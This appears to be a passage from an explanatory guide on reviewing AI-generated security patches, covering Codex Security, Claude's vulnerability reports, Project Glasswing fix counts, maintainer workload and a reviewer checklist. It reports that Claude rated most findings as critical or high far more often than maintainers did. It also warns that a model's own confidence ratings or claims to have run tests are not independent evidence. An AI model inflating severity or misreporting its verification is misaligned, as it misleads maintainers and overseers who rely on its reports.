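OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes an agent that first builds a threat model, which reviewers can read and edit, of where attackers could enter the program and which data needs protection. The agent then tries to reproduce each suspected vulnerability in an isolated environment and proposes a patch, but doesn't change the code itself. OpenAI advises customers to put the patch through their normal review process and to run Codex Code Review on it. This second tool may catch regressions, but because it comes from the same company, it may miss some of the same problems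 as the agent.

Anthropic's rule has the strictest wording. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) requires a person to review and approve every patch before anyone can implement it. Each finding comes with a CWE category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning* adds that Claude explains the likely impact and how to reproduce the problem. The model produces both the finding and its confidence rating, so a high rating doesn't independently confirm the finding.

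#### Published error rates

The companies' published figures mostly concern vulnerability detection. OpenAI reported that false positives fell by more than 50% during Codex Security's trial phase and cases of exaggerated severity by more than 90%. These are relative reductions, so they don't show how many errors remain. Anthropic reports that outside experts confirmed 94.2% of Claude's findings. Google's figure of 72 fixes counts only successes, but calculating an acceptance rate would also require the number of patches that projects rejected.

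Reviewers need to know how often proposed patches are wrong, which detection accuracy doesn't measure. A product could identify every vulnerability correctly and still repair half of them badly. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025), which examined patches by the older model Llama 3.3 and by coding agents, recommends that model-written patches go through the same code review and security checks as any other change.

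### The load on maintainers

Review takes time, and AI has made vulnerabilities much faster to find than to fix. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender* reports that discovery now takes minutes to days, while developing, testing and approving a patch takes 20 to 70 days.

Anthropic's work on open-source software shows the same gap. Its Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organizations access to its strongest models to find and repair vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2, 2026:

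| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reports went to 680 projects. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how fast it can report vulnerabilities, and it has confirmed some that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. To move faster, it sends some findings to maintainers without outside review, including to those who ask for them. These findings make up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%). They may include false positives, and the 94.2% confirmation rate doesn't cover them.

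#### Two counts of the fixes

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with the status of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Garrity counted 217 findings marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By this count, about 4% of the reported flaws have a fix.

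The dashboard's count of 629 gives about 12%. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that this count includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. The ledger marks only 217 of these as "fixed".

The apparent rate of progress also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November, while Claude models found nearly 12,000 more possible vulnerabilities. But the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from the September total of 421 given in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Maintainers were repairing flaws much faster than the ledger suggests, though still far more slowly than the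 models were finding them.

#### What the reports cost

Even a false report takes time to dismiss. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were real but low severity, and nine were still undecided. An earlier batch of five supposedly confirmed findings had taken hours to check and contained one vulnerability, also low severity. Since October 26, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports.

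Claude's severity ratings don't reliably show maintainers where to start. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Some reports also covered the same fault. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that several totals fell in November after the company found that many reported findings duplicated others.

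These conditions favor quick approval. A maintainer with dozens of open reports can close one in minutes by merging a patch that passes the tests, while understanding the fault may take hours. Anthropic aims to include suggested fixes where it can and to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle. A suggested fix saves work if the maintainer checks it, but it also makes skipping the diagnosis easier. Nobody has measured how often maintainers skip it with Anthropic's reports, and the count of 629 patched flaws doesn't show how carefully maintainers reviewed the patches or how many a model wrote.

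### The cost of waiting

Slow review is also risky, because a vulnerability stays open until someone repairs it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit vulnerabilities. Attackers can also learn from a published patch, and Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) describes a system that did so without human involvement. Users may therefore have little time to install a fix once it is public.

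Few of these flaws seem to lead to attacks soon after they become public. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic. This count includes only attacks that someone noticed, and it doesn't cover the thousands of reported flaws that are still private. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, although that doesn't make its count wrong.

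A simple calculation can help with the choice between quick approval and careful review. Suppose review takes *d* days and catches a wrong patch in a share *c* of cases. Without review, a wrong patch would leave the program vulnerable for another *T* days before anyone noticed. Review reduces the average time that the program is vulnerable if

```
d < c × T
```

For example, if review takes two days and catches a wrong patch 15% of the time, and a wrong patch would otherwise go unnoticed for 100 days, those two days of review save an average of 15 days. Wrong patches can last far longer than 100 days. The incomplete fix in plexus-utils, described earlier, lasted from 2016 to 2025.

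The calculation assumes the danger is the same every day. If attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, the next two days matter more, and it may be better to deploy a plausible patch immediately and finish the review afterwards. The team should keep the finding open until the review is complete, so nobody mistakes the emergency patch for a confirmed repair.

A published patch that doesn't work may also be more dangerous than the calculation suggests. It shows attackers where the fault is, while users who have installed it believe they are safe.

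### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer can ask for four things that a clean scan doesn't provide. The earlier student lookup, which built an SQL query from strings, shows what each one adds.

1. The cause in words. "Bandit reported B608" only names the alert. A useful explanation is that the function puts the name into the text of the command, so a quotation mark in the name can change what the command does. This explanation makes a prediction that the reviewer can test without knowing anything about attacks: searching the original function for a student called O'Brien should fail. If the prediction is wrong, the model may have misunderstood the fault.

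2. The smallest change that removes the cause. Here, that is one line with a placeholder and a separate value. A short patch lets the reviewer ask why each line changed, and anything unrelated can go into a separate patch.

3. A test that fails before the change and passes after it. If a test passes on both versions, it may protect existing behavior, but it provides no evidence that the patch repaired the fault. A suitable test for the lookup might be:

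```python
def test_find_student():
    cursor = database_with_students("Alice", "Bob")
    assert find_student(cursor, "' OR TRUE; --") == []
    assert len(find_student(cursor, "Alice")) == 1
```

The original function fails this test because the attack returns both students, while the version with a placeholder passes. The line about Alice catches a function that blocks the attack by always returning an empty list. Reviewers should run the test on both versions themselves, because a model's report that it did so is only another part of its explanation.

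4. Checks that the loop did not see. A team can write several attacks and give the loop only some of them, as Biolo and colleagues did with their participants. For GitHub's agent, a reviewer could run the custom or security-extended queries that the agent's own validation leaves out. The O'Brien search is a good hidden check for the lookup, since it should work normally after the repair. If a hidden check fails and the reviewer sends the result back to the model, the check becomes part of the loop, and the next version needs a new one.
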